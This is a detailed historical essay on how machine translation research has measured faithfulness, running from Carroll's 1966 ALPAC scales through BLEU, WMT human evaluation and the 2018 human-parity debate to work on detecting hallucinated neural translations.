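# What machine translation research learned about measuring faithfulness

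## Meaning, readability and the first automatic score, 1966 to 2010

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text from one human language into another. Researchers have built such systems since the 1950s, and for almost as long they have argued about how to tell a good translation from a bad one. This is difficult partly because a translation can be hard to read, differ in meaning from the original, or both.

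In machine translation research, the source is the text to be translated. A reference is a trusted translation of the source, usually by a professional, that evaluators use for comparison. A system is a translation program, and its output is the translation it produces. Evaluators normally divide a text into segments (single sentences or short passages), score each one, and average the scores to score the system. A metric is a program that produces these scores without a human judge.

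A short example shows how the two kinds of failure come apart:

- Source: "Die Behörde hat den Antrag nicht abgelehnt."
- Reference: "The authority did not reject the application."
- Output A: "The authority rejected the application."
- Output B: "The authority have not rejected application."

Output A is flawless English, but it reverses the decision, and an applicant who reads no German could not tell. Output B has an awkward verb and lacks an article, but its reader learns what the authority did. Researchers would say that A lacks adequacy, which is how fully and correctly an output conveys the meaning of its source. Fluency is how grammatical and natural an output is to a reader who does not look at the source. An output is faithful if it adds nothing to the source's meaning, omits nothing from it and changes nothing in it, so a fluent output can still be unfaithful.

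### Carroll's experiment for ALPAC

In 1964 the US government set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, to review progress in machine translation. The committee was so sceptical in its 1966 report that the government sharply cut the field's funding. The committee also paid for an experiment by one of its members, the Harvard psychologist John B. Carroll, which became about as influential as the report.

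Carroll (1966), in *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, started from two requirements. A translation should be intelligible, so that it reads like normal edited prose. It should also have fidelity, twisting or contradicting the intended meaning as little as possible. Since a translation could in principle be perfectly clear and completely wrong, Carroll wanted a separate scale for each.

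Carroll used three human translations (one published, two dictated quickly) and three machine translations of a Russian book on cybernetics. He had planned to use the published translation as the standard of comparison, but it contained several questionable and possibly misleading passages, so two Harvard Slavic specialists made a new translation for that purpose. He drew 36 sentences at random from each of four passages, 144 in all. Raters saw the sentences in shuffled order and out of context, and no rater saw the same sentence in more than one translation.

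To build the scales, Carroll sorted about 200 practice sentences into nine piles that seemed evenly spaced in quality, then wrote a description of each pile. Raters judged intelligibility by reading only the translation. Carroll measured fidelity indirectly. Raters first took what meaning they could from the translation, then read the original and judged how much new information it added. A higher score therefore meant a less faithful translation.

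| Point | Intelligibility of the translation | Informativeness of the original, read afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Perfectly clear, no flaws of style | Makes all the difference; obligatory where the original reverses or completely changes the meaning |
| 8 | Clear, with small slips that are easy to correct | Greatly changes the reader's impression, short of a reversal |
| 7 | Generally clear, but clumsier than 8 | Between 6 and 8 |
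| 6 | General idea clear almost at once, full understanding hampered | Adds a good deal about structure and words; puts the reader on the right track |
| 5 | General idea clear only after considerable study | Between 4 and 6 |
| 4 | Looks like a sentence but is more unintelligible than not | Adds something about structure; may correct minor misunderstandings |
| 3 | Reads like nonsense, though study allows a guess | Corrects one or two word meanings, giving a slightly different twist |
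| 2 | Almost hopeless even after study | Adds no new meaning, only confidence |
| 1 | Hopeless | Adds nothing at all |
| 0 | (not used) | Contains less than the translation; the translator added something, apparently to help the reader |

These scales separate the two outputs sharply. Output A would get a 9 for intelligibility and, by explicit rule, a 9 for informativeness, which is the worst mark on that scale. Output B might get an 8 for intelligibility and a 1 or 2 for informativeness.

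The scale, however, detects omissions and contradictions much better than inventions. Carroll regarded unjustified additions as a failure of fidelity, but the raters scored how much the original added to the translation. If a translation contained an invented detail that nothing in the original contradicted, the original would be less informative than the translation. The nearest description is point 0, at the bottom of the scale, which Carroll wrote for helpful additions.

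Two groups of eighteen men did the rating. The first group were Harvard science students with high verbal test scores and no Russian, who compared each translation with the specialists' English version. The second group could read Russian well and compared each translation with the original. Everyone had an hour of practice and then three sessions of about ninety minutes, with a stopwatch to record how long each sentence took to read and rate.

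ALPAC's *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966) gives the students' average ratings. For intelligibility, the human translations scored 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations scored 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73, close to the point on the scale where readers grasp the general idea only after considerable study. Machine-translated sentences also took about twice as long to read. The students agreed with one another better than the Russian readers did, and their ratings separated the six translations more clearly. Students are also easier to find than bilinguals. However, relying on them assumes that the specialists' English version was right, which the experiment could not check.

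The most important result for later work was that intelligibility and informativeness scores, averaged over a whole translation, had an almost perfect inverse correlation and added up to roughly 10. Carroll concluded that intelligibility ratings alone would be entirely adequate for evaluating scientific translations. If this were true in general, evaluators would not need to check meaning at all.

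The two ratings matched less closely on single sentences. One Russian sentence meant "by no means every machine may be called an automaton." The careful, published human translation had "each machine is far from being called an automaton", which denies the name to all machines instead of some. The students gave it 8.33 for intelligibility and then, after seeing the correct version, 5.67 for informativeness. A clumsy machine translation of another sentence got the opposite result, 5.33 for intelligibility and a perfect 1.00 for informativeness. Carroll advised collecting both ratings after all, in case some translator or program was particularly prone to infidelity, and watching for totals that strayed from 10, as Output A's would at 18.

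The correlation was measured on six translations of one book, made when machine errors tended to wreck the grammar and the meaning together. It might not hold for a system whose errors left the grammar intact.

### The DARPA evaluations

The same distinction returned in the 1990s, when the US Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) funded three translation systems. IBM's Candide translated French with statistical models. Pangloss, from three universities, translated Spanish using hand-built knowledge, and Lingstat, from Dragon Systems, translated Japanese with a mixture of methods. Because the systems worked on very different principles, the agency needed tests that favoured none of them.

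ARPA's first evaluation, in 1992, used panels of professional translators, who graded the outputs as if a human translator had written them. White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994), in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, explained why the organisers abandoned this method. It was hard to get enough experts for a week or more and harder to get them to agree, and the machines made so many unfamiliar kinds of errors that the organisers had to change the grading scheme anyway. The organisers also dropped a comprehension test in which professionals translated English articles into the foreign language and the systems translated them back, because either translation could have caused a wrong answer.

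What replaced these was a set of three tests that ordinary English speakers could do without knowing the source language. The clearest definitions are in White (1995), in *Approaches to Black Box MT Evaluation*:

- Adequacy. The organisers cut an expert reference translation into fragments, mostly between 5 and 20 words long. For each fragment the evaluator judged, from 1 to 5, how far its information was present in the output, however bad the English.
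- Fluency. The evaluator judged each sentence of the output from 1 to 5 for how much it resembled good English, with no reference to look at.
- Informativeness. The evaluator read the output and answered six multiple-choice questions about its content, with "none of the above" and "cannot be determined" among the choices. The test was of the text and not of the reader. (The word has nearly the opposite sense from Carroll's: here a high score is good.)

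For the first two tests, White and colleagues rescaled each mark to between 0 and 1 by subtracting one and dividing by four, then averaged the results over all the fragments or sentences in a passage. The score for the third test was the share of correct answers.

Separate tests soon proved useful. White and O'Connell's *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* compared Candide, a statistical system, with Systran, a long-established commercial one, in the 1993 round. Candide wrote slightly better English (fluency 0.580 to 0.540) but conveyed less of the French texts' meaning (adequacy 0.670 to 0.743). In the January 1994 results for Japanese, Lingstat had the highest comprehension score among the fully automatic systems but the lowest scores for both fluency and adequacy.

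White nevertheless found that all three tests correlated and seemed to reflect a common underlying quality. Adequacy and informativeness behaved most alike, as expected of two tests of content, and White suggested dropping one of them to save time while keeping fluency separate.

Two weaknesses of the scales were already visible. First, the same mark meant different things to different panels. White's team mixed some translations from the January 1994 round into the next one and found that the new evaluators gave the same texts lower marks for fluency. Without that check, the systems would have appeared to be getting worse. Second, the adequacy scale ran from information that was missing or almost incomprehensible to information that was completely present, with no rule for information that the output contradicted. An evaluator looking for "did not reject the application" in output A would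 find the application, the authority and a rejection. Carroll's rule would have required the worst mark, but the DARPA scale left the decision to the evaluator.

### BLEU

All these tests needed people and took weeks or months, but developers who changed their systems daily wanted to know the same day whether a change had helped. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced an automatic score called BLEU ("bilingual evaluation understudy"). It is based on the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one.

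BLEU measures closeness by counting shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. It starts from the proportion of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Without a limit on matches, an output consisting of the word "the" seven times would score 7 out of 7 against "The cat is on the mat". BLEU therefore caps the credit for each n-gram at the most times it occurs in any single reference, which reduces that score to 2 out of 7. This capped proportion is called the modified precision, written pₙ.

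Precision has a second loophole, which is that very short outputs do well. The output "of the" could have perfect precision and still be useless. The usual remedy is to measure recall as well, the share of the reference that the output covers, but BLEU allows several references with different wordings, and a good translation should not try to cover them all. Papineni and colleagues used a brevity penalty instead. With c for the length of the output and r for the length of the closest reference, both added up over the whole test set:

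BP = 1 if c > r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

BLEU = BP × exp( w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + … + w_N log p_N )

The standard version uses n-grams of up to four words (N = 4) with equal weights, wₙ = 1/N, so the second factor is the geometric mean of the four precisions. For a single short sentence, stopping at two-word matches is more useful, and the formula reduces to BP × √(p₁ × p₂). If we count the full stop as a word and ignore capitals, the reference in the example has eight words, and the outputs score as follows.

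| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| One-word matches | 5 of 6 | 5 of 7 |
| Two-word matches | 3 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Length, against 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.717 | 0.867 |
| BLEU | 0.51 | 0.42 |

Output A reverses the meaning but scores 0.51, higher than B's 0.42. Only one of A's six words fails to match ("rejected" for "reject"), and the run "the application." stays intact. B has the "not", but that counts as a single matching word, and without the article B loses both a word match and a two-word match. Restoring the article would raise B's score by 0.15, to 0.57. Restoring "not" in A, to give "The authority not rejected the application", would add only 0.06, for the same 0.57, although the whole decision depends on that word.

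Papineni and colleagues had suggested that single-word matches reflect adequacy and matches of longer word sequences reflect fluency. The claim about adequacy is doubtful, because an output can share nearly all its words with the reference and still contradict it.

BLEU's designers intended it for large test sets. They warned in a footnote that scores for individual sentences would often differ from human judgments, and relied on the differences cancelling out over many sentences. With four-word matches included, for example, A and B would both score zero, because neither shares a four-word run with the reference. The designers tested BLEU on five translations of about 500 sentences of Chinese news, three by commercial programs and two by humans. Two groups of ten judges rated a sample from 1 to 5. BLEU's overall scores for the five translations had a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings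 of the English-speaking group and 0.96 with those of a group of native Chinese speakers who also knew English.

Those numbers are high, but they come from only five data points, two of which were humans well ahead of the machines. The group behind the 0.99 judged only readability and fluency. The experiment showed that BLEU could rank five quite different translators correctly, but it gave little evidence about whether BLEU could detect a fluent translation with the wrong meaning. BLEU's errors cancel out only if they are scattered at random among the systems, and BLEU would consistently overrate a system that regularly wrote sentences like A.

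### The case against BLEU

Within a few years BLEU was widely used. In 2006 Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn complained in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* that conference papers routinely cited a higher BLEU score as evidence of better translation, without showing a single translated sentence. Developers were also tuning their systems directly to raise the score. Carroll had warned in 1966 that any objective measure of the text itself could be used to produce translations, and that evaluating them by the same measure would then be circular.

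They argued first from the number of ways an output can be reordered without lowering its BLEU score. BLEU does not constrain the order of matching runs, so a sentence can be cut wherever two neighbouring words do not form a match, and the pieces can be shuffled. An output of k words with b two-word matches has k − b pieces, so at least (k − b)! orderings score the same or higher. One 18-word output with 10 such matches had 8!, or 40,320, orderings, and for some sentences from a competitive system the number exceeded 10⁷³. Output A has three pieces, and reordering them as "The application. Rejected the authority" also gives a score of 0.51. Human judges are unlikely to rate all these variants alike, so a higher score cannot by itself guarantee a better translation.

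This is a theoretical point, as the three researchers admitted, because real systems do not shuffle their sentences at random. BLEU's treatment of words is a more practical problem. It counts a synonym as a match only if one of the references uses it, and it penalises leaving out a content word no more than leaving out a function word. In one of their examples, the reference reported that the Iranian politician Kharazi would boycott a conference. One output garbled this and left out the boycott. Another conveyed everything, but used "will not attend" for "would boycott" and "interfering" for "meddling". The two had similar numbers of matches (27 single words against 24, and 15 three-word runs each). Two judges gave the first output 3 and 2 for adequacy, and the second 5 and 4.

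In the 2005 evaluation by the US standards institute NIST, the Arabic-to-English entry that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. English speakers had produced that entry by choosing among machine-made phrase translations and editing the result. The other six entries came from statistical systems of one type, trained on the same data, and most had been tuned on BLEU. Across all seven entries, BLEU accounted for only 14% of the variation in adequacy scores and almost none of the variation in fluency. Without the human-edited entry, it accounted for 87% and 74%.

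One could dismiss a half-human entry as a special case, so Callison-Burch and his co-authors also tested Systran, which translated using hand-written rules. They trained a statistical French-to-English system on a sixty-fourth of the available data, which gave it a BLEU score slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences, and their ratings showed that BLEU had vastly underestimated Systran. A larger comparison the following summer found the same problem. Koehn and Monz (2006), in *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages*, reported German-to-English BLEU scores of 15.9 for Systran and 18.1 for a statistical system from Valencia. For adequacy, Systran scored 0.05 points below the average of the outputs on the same screen, while Valencia scored 0.55 below.

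Callison-Burch and colleagues still thought BLEU suitable for following broad changes to one system or comparing systems built in similar ways, but not for comparing different kinds of system or for detecting errors that are rare or that BLEU models badly. A lost negation is both rare and badly modelled by BLEU.

Other researchers looked for an automatic score closer to meaning. Padó, Galley and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating MT output with entailment technology*, cited the 2006 critique and used programs that test whether one sentence follows from another. That is at least the right kind of test for output A, which does not follow from the reference and contradicts it.

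### From two scales to one ranking

Because automatic scores were so rough, human judgment had to remain the standard, and researchers turned to the problem of its reliability. They worked on it at WMT, a yearly workshop (later the Conference on Machine Translation) where research groups translate the same texts and organisers compare the results. The first shared task, in 2005, used only BLEU. In 2006 the organisers added human judges, who used two five-point scales that had become standard in the NIST evaluations. The judges rated adequacy by whether the output conveyed all, most, much, little or none of the meaning, and fluency by whether its English was flawless, good, non-native, disfluent or incomprehensible.

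The judges, mostly participants and volunteers, got these definitions and no further instructions, and their scoring varied widely. Koehn and Monz reported that one judge's average for adequacy was 2.56 and another's was 4.13. Each screen showed five translations of the same sentence, so judges tended to use the scores to rank them. The best of five muddled translations might get the same 4 as a nearly perfect translation of another sentence. Almost all the judges said they had trouble keeping a consistent standard, and almost all preferred to rank outputs in future.

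The organisers tried this the next year alongside the old scales. In *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) gave judges a one-line instruction to rank the translations of a sentence from best to worst, with ties allowed. Agreement was higher with ranking than with the scales, both between judges and when one judge saw the same item twice. *Manual Metrics*, an online research bibliography, lists a paper from the same workshop in which Vilar, Leusch and colleagues argued on the same grounds for comparing systems in pairs.

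The fluency and adequacy scales were dropped in 2008 because marking was slow and judges often disagreed. *Further Meta-Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2008) reported that judges had needed 26 seconds on average to mark one sentence for fluency and adequacy, and that the agreement between them, measured by kappa, was between 0.225 and 0.25. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for what random marking would produce and 1 for perfect agreement. If two judges would agree by chance one time in five, a kappa of 0.225 means that they gave a sentence the same mark 38% of the time. Such an unreliable measure is hard to defend, but ranking translations did not solve the problem either. Later studies found only modest consistency even when a single judge saw the same pair of translations twice.

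The second argument for the change is weaker. Judges' fluency and adequacy marks correlated so strongly that Callison-Burch and colleagues suspected in 2007 that the distinction itself might be false. But the WMT judges could see the source, the reference and up to five outputs when making either kind of judgment, whereas Carroll's raters and the DARPA evaluators had judged readability without seeing any correct version. Judges who can see a correct translation are likely to give similar marks for fluency and adequacy, so the correlation may reflect how the task was presented as much as any real link between the two qualities.

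The ranking instruction left "best" undefined, and that is where the cost lies. One judge prefers A because it is good English. Another prefers B because it is right. Both have followed the instruction, and the results contain two conflicting preferences with no trace of the reason for either. Nor does a rank carry any distance, so a reversed decision and a missing article can each put an output one place below its neighbour. A first place may also go to the least bad of five wrong translations. WMT did keep one absolute question in 2008, a yes-or-no judgment of whether the translation of a short phrase was acceptable, but that too left the kind of fault unrecorded. (Under MQM, a later scheme in which experts mark each error and its severity, A's one major error outweighs B's minor ones.)

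The 1993 figures illustrate this loss for whole systems. Candide was more fluent and Systran more adequate, so anyone choosing between them could weigh fluency against adequacy. A single ranking would have placed one system above the other and hidden that trade-off.

A few of the 2006 judges had asked the organisers for a change in the other direction. They wanted adequacy split into two questions, whether the translation covers all the source words and whether it has the same meaning. The answers can differ, as with Output A, which covers every word of its source except "nicht" ("not") and so loses the negation.

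## Neural systems that read well and mistranslate, 2015 to 2019

Between about 2015 and 2017, neural networks displaced statistical systems in most translation research and in services such as Google Translate. They produced far more fluent sentences than their predecessors. Because of how they build sentences, they also produced more translations that read perfectly but got the meaning wrong.

### How a neural system writes a sentence

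Most statistical systems of the 2000s were phrase-based. Such a system cuts the source into runs of a few words, looks up each run in a table built from human translations, and arranges the results. It ranks arrangements higher when their short word sequences are common in the target language. It has to cover every source word exactly once, and it usually copies any word missing from its table into the output unchanged. Readers could normally tell when a phrase-based system had translated badly, because the output contained an untranslated word or had a strange word order.

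A neural system has no such table. It writes one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be only part of a word):

1. An encoder turns each source word into a list of numbers that also reflects the words around it.
2. A decoder combines the words it has already written with a weighted average of the encoder's numbers. The weights, called attention, determine how much each source word contributes to the next output word.
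3. From this combination the decoder calculates a probability for every word in its vocabulary.
4. It adds a likely word to the output and goes back to step 2, until the likeliest choice is a marker that ends the sentence.

If x is the source and y₁, y₂ and so on are the output words, the probability of a whole translation is a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

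Every factor after the first depends on both the source and the words so far. Bayes' rule separates the two influences. With "prefix" for the words so far and w for a candidate next word:

P(w | prefix, x) = P(w | prefix) × [ P(x | prefix, w) / P(x | prefix) ]

The first term on the right measures how naturally w continues the sentence, regardless of the source. The term in brackets measures how much better the source fits the output once w is added. A network does not calculate the two separately, but the split shows what happens when it gets little information from the source, perhaps because the vocabulary is unfamiliar. The bracketed term is then close to 1 for every candidate, so the first term determines which word is chosen. The decoder keeps producing good English that has less and less to do with the source.

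Training encourages fluent mistranslation. The network learns to predict each word of a human translation from the source and the words before it in that translation. Those preceding words are often enough to predict the next one, so the network can do well in training without attending closely to the source. They are also always correct in training, whereas in use the network has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes.

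In the sentence about the authority and the application, if the decoder has produced "The authority did", then "not" is a very natural next word. If it has produced "The authority rejected", the natural continuation is "the application", and each later step is as fluent as in a correct translation. The decoder does not check at any step whether the output reflects "nicht".

### Evidence that the errors had changed

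Early comparisons found that neural systems reduced visible errors, such as wrong word order, more than errors in word choice. *Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation Quality* (Bentivogli, Bisazza and colleagues, 2016) compared a neural system with a strong phrase-based one, using professional corrections of their English-to-German translations of TED talks. The neural system made about half as many word-order errors but only 17% fewer word-choice errors.

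In *Is Neural Machine Translation the New State of the Art?*, Castilho, Moorkens and colleagues (2017) reported comparisons of neural and phrase-based systems on product listings, Chinese patents and online course materials. Professional translators rated the neural versions of the course materials more fluent in all four languages tested (German, Greek, Portuguese and Russian), but adequacy results were inconsistent. On patents, reviewers found more omissions in the neural output and more badly built sentences in the phrase-based output. For product listings, raters preferred the phrase-based system more than half the time. The researchers warned their field not to oversell neural translation.

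Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, showed what happened when the source was unlike the training data. They trained German-to-English systems of both types on five kinds of text and tested every system on all five. The neural system trained on medical text scored 39.4 BLEU on medical text but 3.9 on legal text. Its phrase-based counterpart fell less far, from 43.5 to 10.2. Their example sentence was "Schaue um dich herum", which means "Look around you":

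| Training text | Neural output | Phrase-based output |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Sughum gravecorn. | In order to implement dich Schaue. |
| Software | Switches to paused. | To Schaue by itself. |
| Koran | Take heed of your own souls. | And you see. |
| Film subtitles | Look around you. | Look around you. |

The contrast is not perfect. "Sughum gravecorn" would fool nobody, and "And you see" is a smooth phrase-based mistranslation. But most of the phrase-based failures give themselves away by leaving "Schaue" in German, while "Take heed of your own souls" is a good English sentence that happens to have nothing to do with the source. (Researchers soon named such detached output hallucination.)

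Too little training data had the same effect. Koehn and Knowles also trained English-to-Spanish systems on growing shares of one text collection and had them translate the headline "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama". With about 400,000 words of training text, the neural system produced Spanish that meant "A coordinating body for the announcement of free determination". A neural system trained on sixteen times as much text got nearly everything right but made the strategy Syrian instead of Republican, an error that is much harder to notice.

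In *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019) tried to count fluent but inadequate translations. They predicted fluency from a grammaticality score, and adequacy from a sentence-level BLEU score combined with a comparison of word meanings in the output and a reference translation. Across six language pairs, neural systems produced fluent but inadequate translations consistently more often than statistical ones. Better systems, such as those adapted to the subject of the text, produced fewer of them.

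The count probably misses many of the most dangerous cases. The comparison of meanings treated each sentence as an unordered bag of words, and by that measure output A is very close to its reference. This kind of method detects sentences about the wrong subject more easily than sentences that reverse a decision.

### What readers trusted

Misleading translations matter less if readers are wary of them. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018) reports a pilot survey that mixed flawed translations in among good ones and measured how people's trust in the system changed. Some of the flawed translations were adequate but not fluent, and others were fluent but not adequate. Participants reacted strongly to the disfluent ones and, to the researchers' surprise, were much less concerned about the inadequate ones.

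The study was small and measured only stated trust, and people with something at stake might be more careful. But its result fits the situation of people who use machine translation because they cannot read the source. They can notice that output B is missing an article, but not that output A is missing a "not". A developer who replaces errors like B's with errors like A's may therefore increase users' trust in a system while making it less trustworthy.

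### Direct Assessment

Evaluators could still catch such errors if they asked about meaning, but the ranking method that WMT had used since 2008 did not include that question. In 2017 the conference replaced it with Direct Assessment, which Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013) had proposed in *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*.

In Direct Assessment, a rater sees one translation beside a reference and moves a slider between 0 and 100 to show how well the translation expresses the reference's meaning. Since raters need to know only one language, organisers could hire crowd workers online. To filter out careless workers, they mixed in damaged copies of some translations and discarded the ratings of anyone who did not reliably score the copies lower than the originals.

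The method also deals with the differences between judges that had plagued the five-point scales. Each rater's scores go through the formula

z = (score − the rater's mean) / the rater's standard deviation

A score of 80 from a rater who averages 70 with a standard deviation of 10 becomes +1, as does a score of 70 from a rater who averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20. The system's result is the average of these standardized scores.

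This gave WMT a way to measure adequacy again. In a variant, bilingual raters compared the translation with the source, so a faulty reference could not mislead them. But both versions relied on crowd workers to notice a small change of meaning in a fluent sentence, and both originally showed each sentence without the surrounding text.

### The 2018 claim of human parity

In March 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that a machine had matched professional translators. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) describes a combination of neural systems tested on the WMT 2017 news test set. Bilingual crowd workers used Direct Assessment to score its output and several human translations against the Chinese source. The best system and a new professional translation both averaged about 69 out of 100, with no statistically significant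 difference. The system scored significantly higher than crowd-sourced translations by non-professionals.

The researchers had defined parity as no significant difference between human and machine scores, so anything that makes the test less sensitive, such as easy texts or inattentive raters, makes parity easier to reach. Two groups therefore repeated the comparison on Microsoft's published translations with a more demanding test.

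Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, hired professional translators and used only news articles originally written in Chinese. The translators compared human and machine versions of single sentences and whole documents side by side and chose the better one. They saw the Chinese source when judging adequacy but not when judging fluency.

| Judgment | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
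|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy, whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The first two rows matter most. When professionals judged how well single sentences conveyed the meaning, they showed no significant preference for the human translation, so better raters alone did not overturn Microsoft's result. Showing them the whole document did overturn it, because many errors are invisible in one sentence. "Antrag" can mean an application or a motion in parliament, and either word may look right by itself, but a translation that uses "application" in one sentence and "motion" in the next obscures what the authority was deciding. The system translated each sentence separately, so it had no way to keep them consistent.

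Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, examined where the test sentences came from. About half of the Chinese sentences were translations from English news. Translators tend to simplify and to carry over some of the original's structure, so such text is easier to translate back into English than text first written in Chinese. When raters read the sentences in their original order, the human translation was rated significantly better than Microsoft's on text first written in Chinese, but there was no significant difference on text first written in English.

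Toral's team also compared professional translators with non-experts. The professionals agreed with one another more and separated human from machine output more clearly. Expert annotators later found a similar gap between human and machine output in WMT's 2020 data, which crowd ratings had not shown. But the verdict changed because of the context and the original language of the texts. These two results are compatible, since Läubli's translators needed the context even though all their texts were originally written in Chinese.

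### Where human and machine translation stand now

These re-tests covered one system from 2018 and do not show that parity is impossible. By 2025 WMT had adopted all their main corrections. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, used texts first written in the source language, showed annotators whole documents and relied mostly on professionals, who marked errors before giving a score from 0 to 100.

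Under these conditions the human translation reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that had one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model from Google, was in the top group of machine systems for 14 of 16 pairs and equalled or beat the human translation in ten. The results varied widely by language:

| Language pair | Human translation | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
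| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

The machine's advantage should be discounted somewhat. The organisers pointed out that the human translations, though done by professionals, may not have been checked the way a sworn or published translation would be, and that annotators may have disliked a translator's style. A single annotator produced all the Czech-to-German scores. In Maasai, the annotators considered both of the nearly tied translations almost worthless.

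The 2025 findings are subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". The argument resembles Toral's objection to translated source text. If most sentences are easy, strong translations all score near the top and a tie means little. Kocmi and colleagues therefore used a program that predicts from the source alone how well systems will translate a text. For news, social media and speech, they removed garbled documents by hand and kept the hardest of the rest. On the resulting test, at least one system produced a near-perfect translation of most segments, but even the best single system often scored below 90. Selecting texts that are hard for machines should favour the human translator, if anyone, which makes Gemini's results more impressive. Literary texts scored highest, but the organisers had too few to filter for difficulty, so the scores are not evidence that literature is easy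 to translate.

Automatic scores would have made Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT the winner, since they ranked it first in every language pair but one. Yet its human score for Icelandic was 63.2, well below Gemini's. Its developers had used automatic metrics as a training signal, and the organisers suggested this as the likely reason for the discrepancy. Carroll had warned of this kind of circularity in 1966.

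For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate nearly all systems, encouraged translators to start from machine output and left many language pairs with no human translation. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, recalculated the results from the released human scores. Human translation from scratch had the highest average. Human post-editing, in which a translator corrects machine output, came eighth when the team averaged scores over segments and second when it averaged them within documents first. The ranking is only approximate, because annotators scored different systems on different segments. Human translations were available in only six of the 16 pairs that the team examined, including Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, where humans had won in 2025.

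Machine systems still produce fluent mistranslations, although the best now match or beat ordinary professional translation in many widely used languages. Human translators keep a lead in others. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a technical report from Tencent, analyzes errors in the company's previous translation model on 5,000 samples of real-world text. Language models acting as judges found at least one accuracy problem in 56.0% of its outputs, and omissions or additions in 21.2%. Some of the problems may be minor, and the judging tool is Tencent's own. Tencent's developers observed that such errors are rarely apparent from a translation's fluency. They report that the new model has cut the share of outputs with omissions or additions by 74%.

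## Hallucinated translations and how they are detected, 2018 to 2026

Translation researchers took several years to agree on what counts as a hallucination. In the clearest cases, such as the Spanish headline about "a coordinating body", almost nothing in the output came from the source.

### From a stress test to a definition

An early definition, from Lee and colleagues in 2018, was really a test of the system. They disturbed the source slightly and watched for a collapse in the translation. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used a simplified version:

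1. Translate a source and compare the output with the reference. Continue only if an adjusted BLEU score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above 0.09.
2. Put one common word at the beginning of the source and translate it again.
3. If the second output scores below 0.01 against the first, count a hallucination.

Misspellings can have the same effect. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an English passage about Republicans voting abroad lost a few letters, and the Chinese output became a notice about administrators' right to delete comments.

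Raunak and colleagues suspected that these collapses happened mostly on sentences the system had memorised. They trained ten systems on different random parts of a German-English collection of 160,000 sentence pairs. To measure how strongly a pair was memorised, they took the average score of its translations by systems trained on it and subtracted the average for systems not trained on it. They then put 30 common words, one at a time, in front of the 100 most memorised source sentences and 100 random ones. At least one word caused a collapse in 51 of the memorised sentences and one of the random ones. The gap was smaller when they measured memorisation by exact matches with the reference, with counts of 8 and 4.

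Systems also hallucinate on unaltered text, which Raunak and colleagues blamed on bad training data. They added 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs to the training data, about 12% of the total, in four different patterns, and had each system translate a German sentence meaning "this is an unpleasant situation that we want to avoid in future".

| Mismatched pairs added | Output |
|---|---|
| None | A correct translation |
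| All sources and all targets different | "the us, in particular, is not alone." |
| Different sources, 21 repeated targets | "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this." |
| 21 repeated sources, different targets | "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades …" |
| 21 repeated sources, each with one repeated target | "that is what she said." |

The test sentence was one of the 21 repeated sources, so the last two systems had been trained on it a thousand times with wrong translations. The second and third systems had not been trained this way, but they also failed on it. The experiment shows that bad training pairs can cause hallucinations, and that the pattern of the noise affects which kind of hallucination occurs. It doesn't show how many hallucinations in ordinary systems are caused by bad pairs.

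Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, gave up artificial disturbance and noise altogether. They studied what a German-to-English system produced from clean text of a familiar kind, and sorted hallucinations by how far the output had come loose from the source:

| Type | What the source means | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory (erroneous repetition) | If the rules make a compromise impossible, one speaks of aporia | "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." |
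| Strongly detached | Bus and metro tickets cost too much, and Stockholm's are the worst | "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm …" |
| Fully detached | Move into the rooms, open the windows, breathe deeply and marvel | "The staff were very friendly and helpful." |

The fully detached output is a stock phrase from hotel reviews, and the source sounds like a hotel advertisement. But of 44 different fully detached translations, only four exactly matched a training reference, although others contained long strings that were common in the training data.

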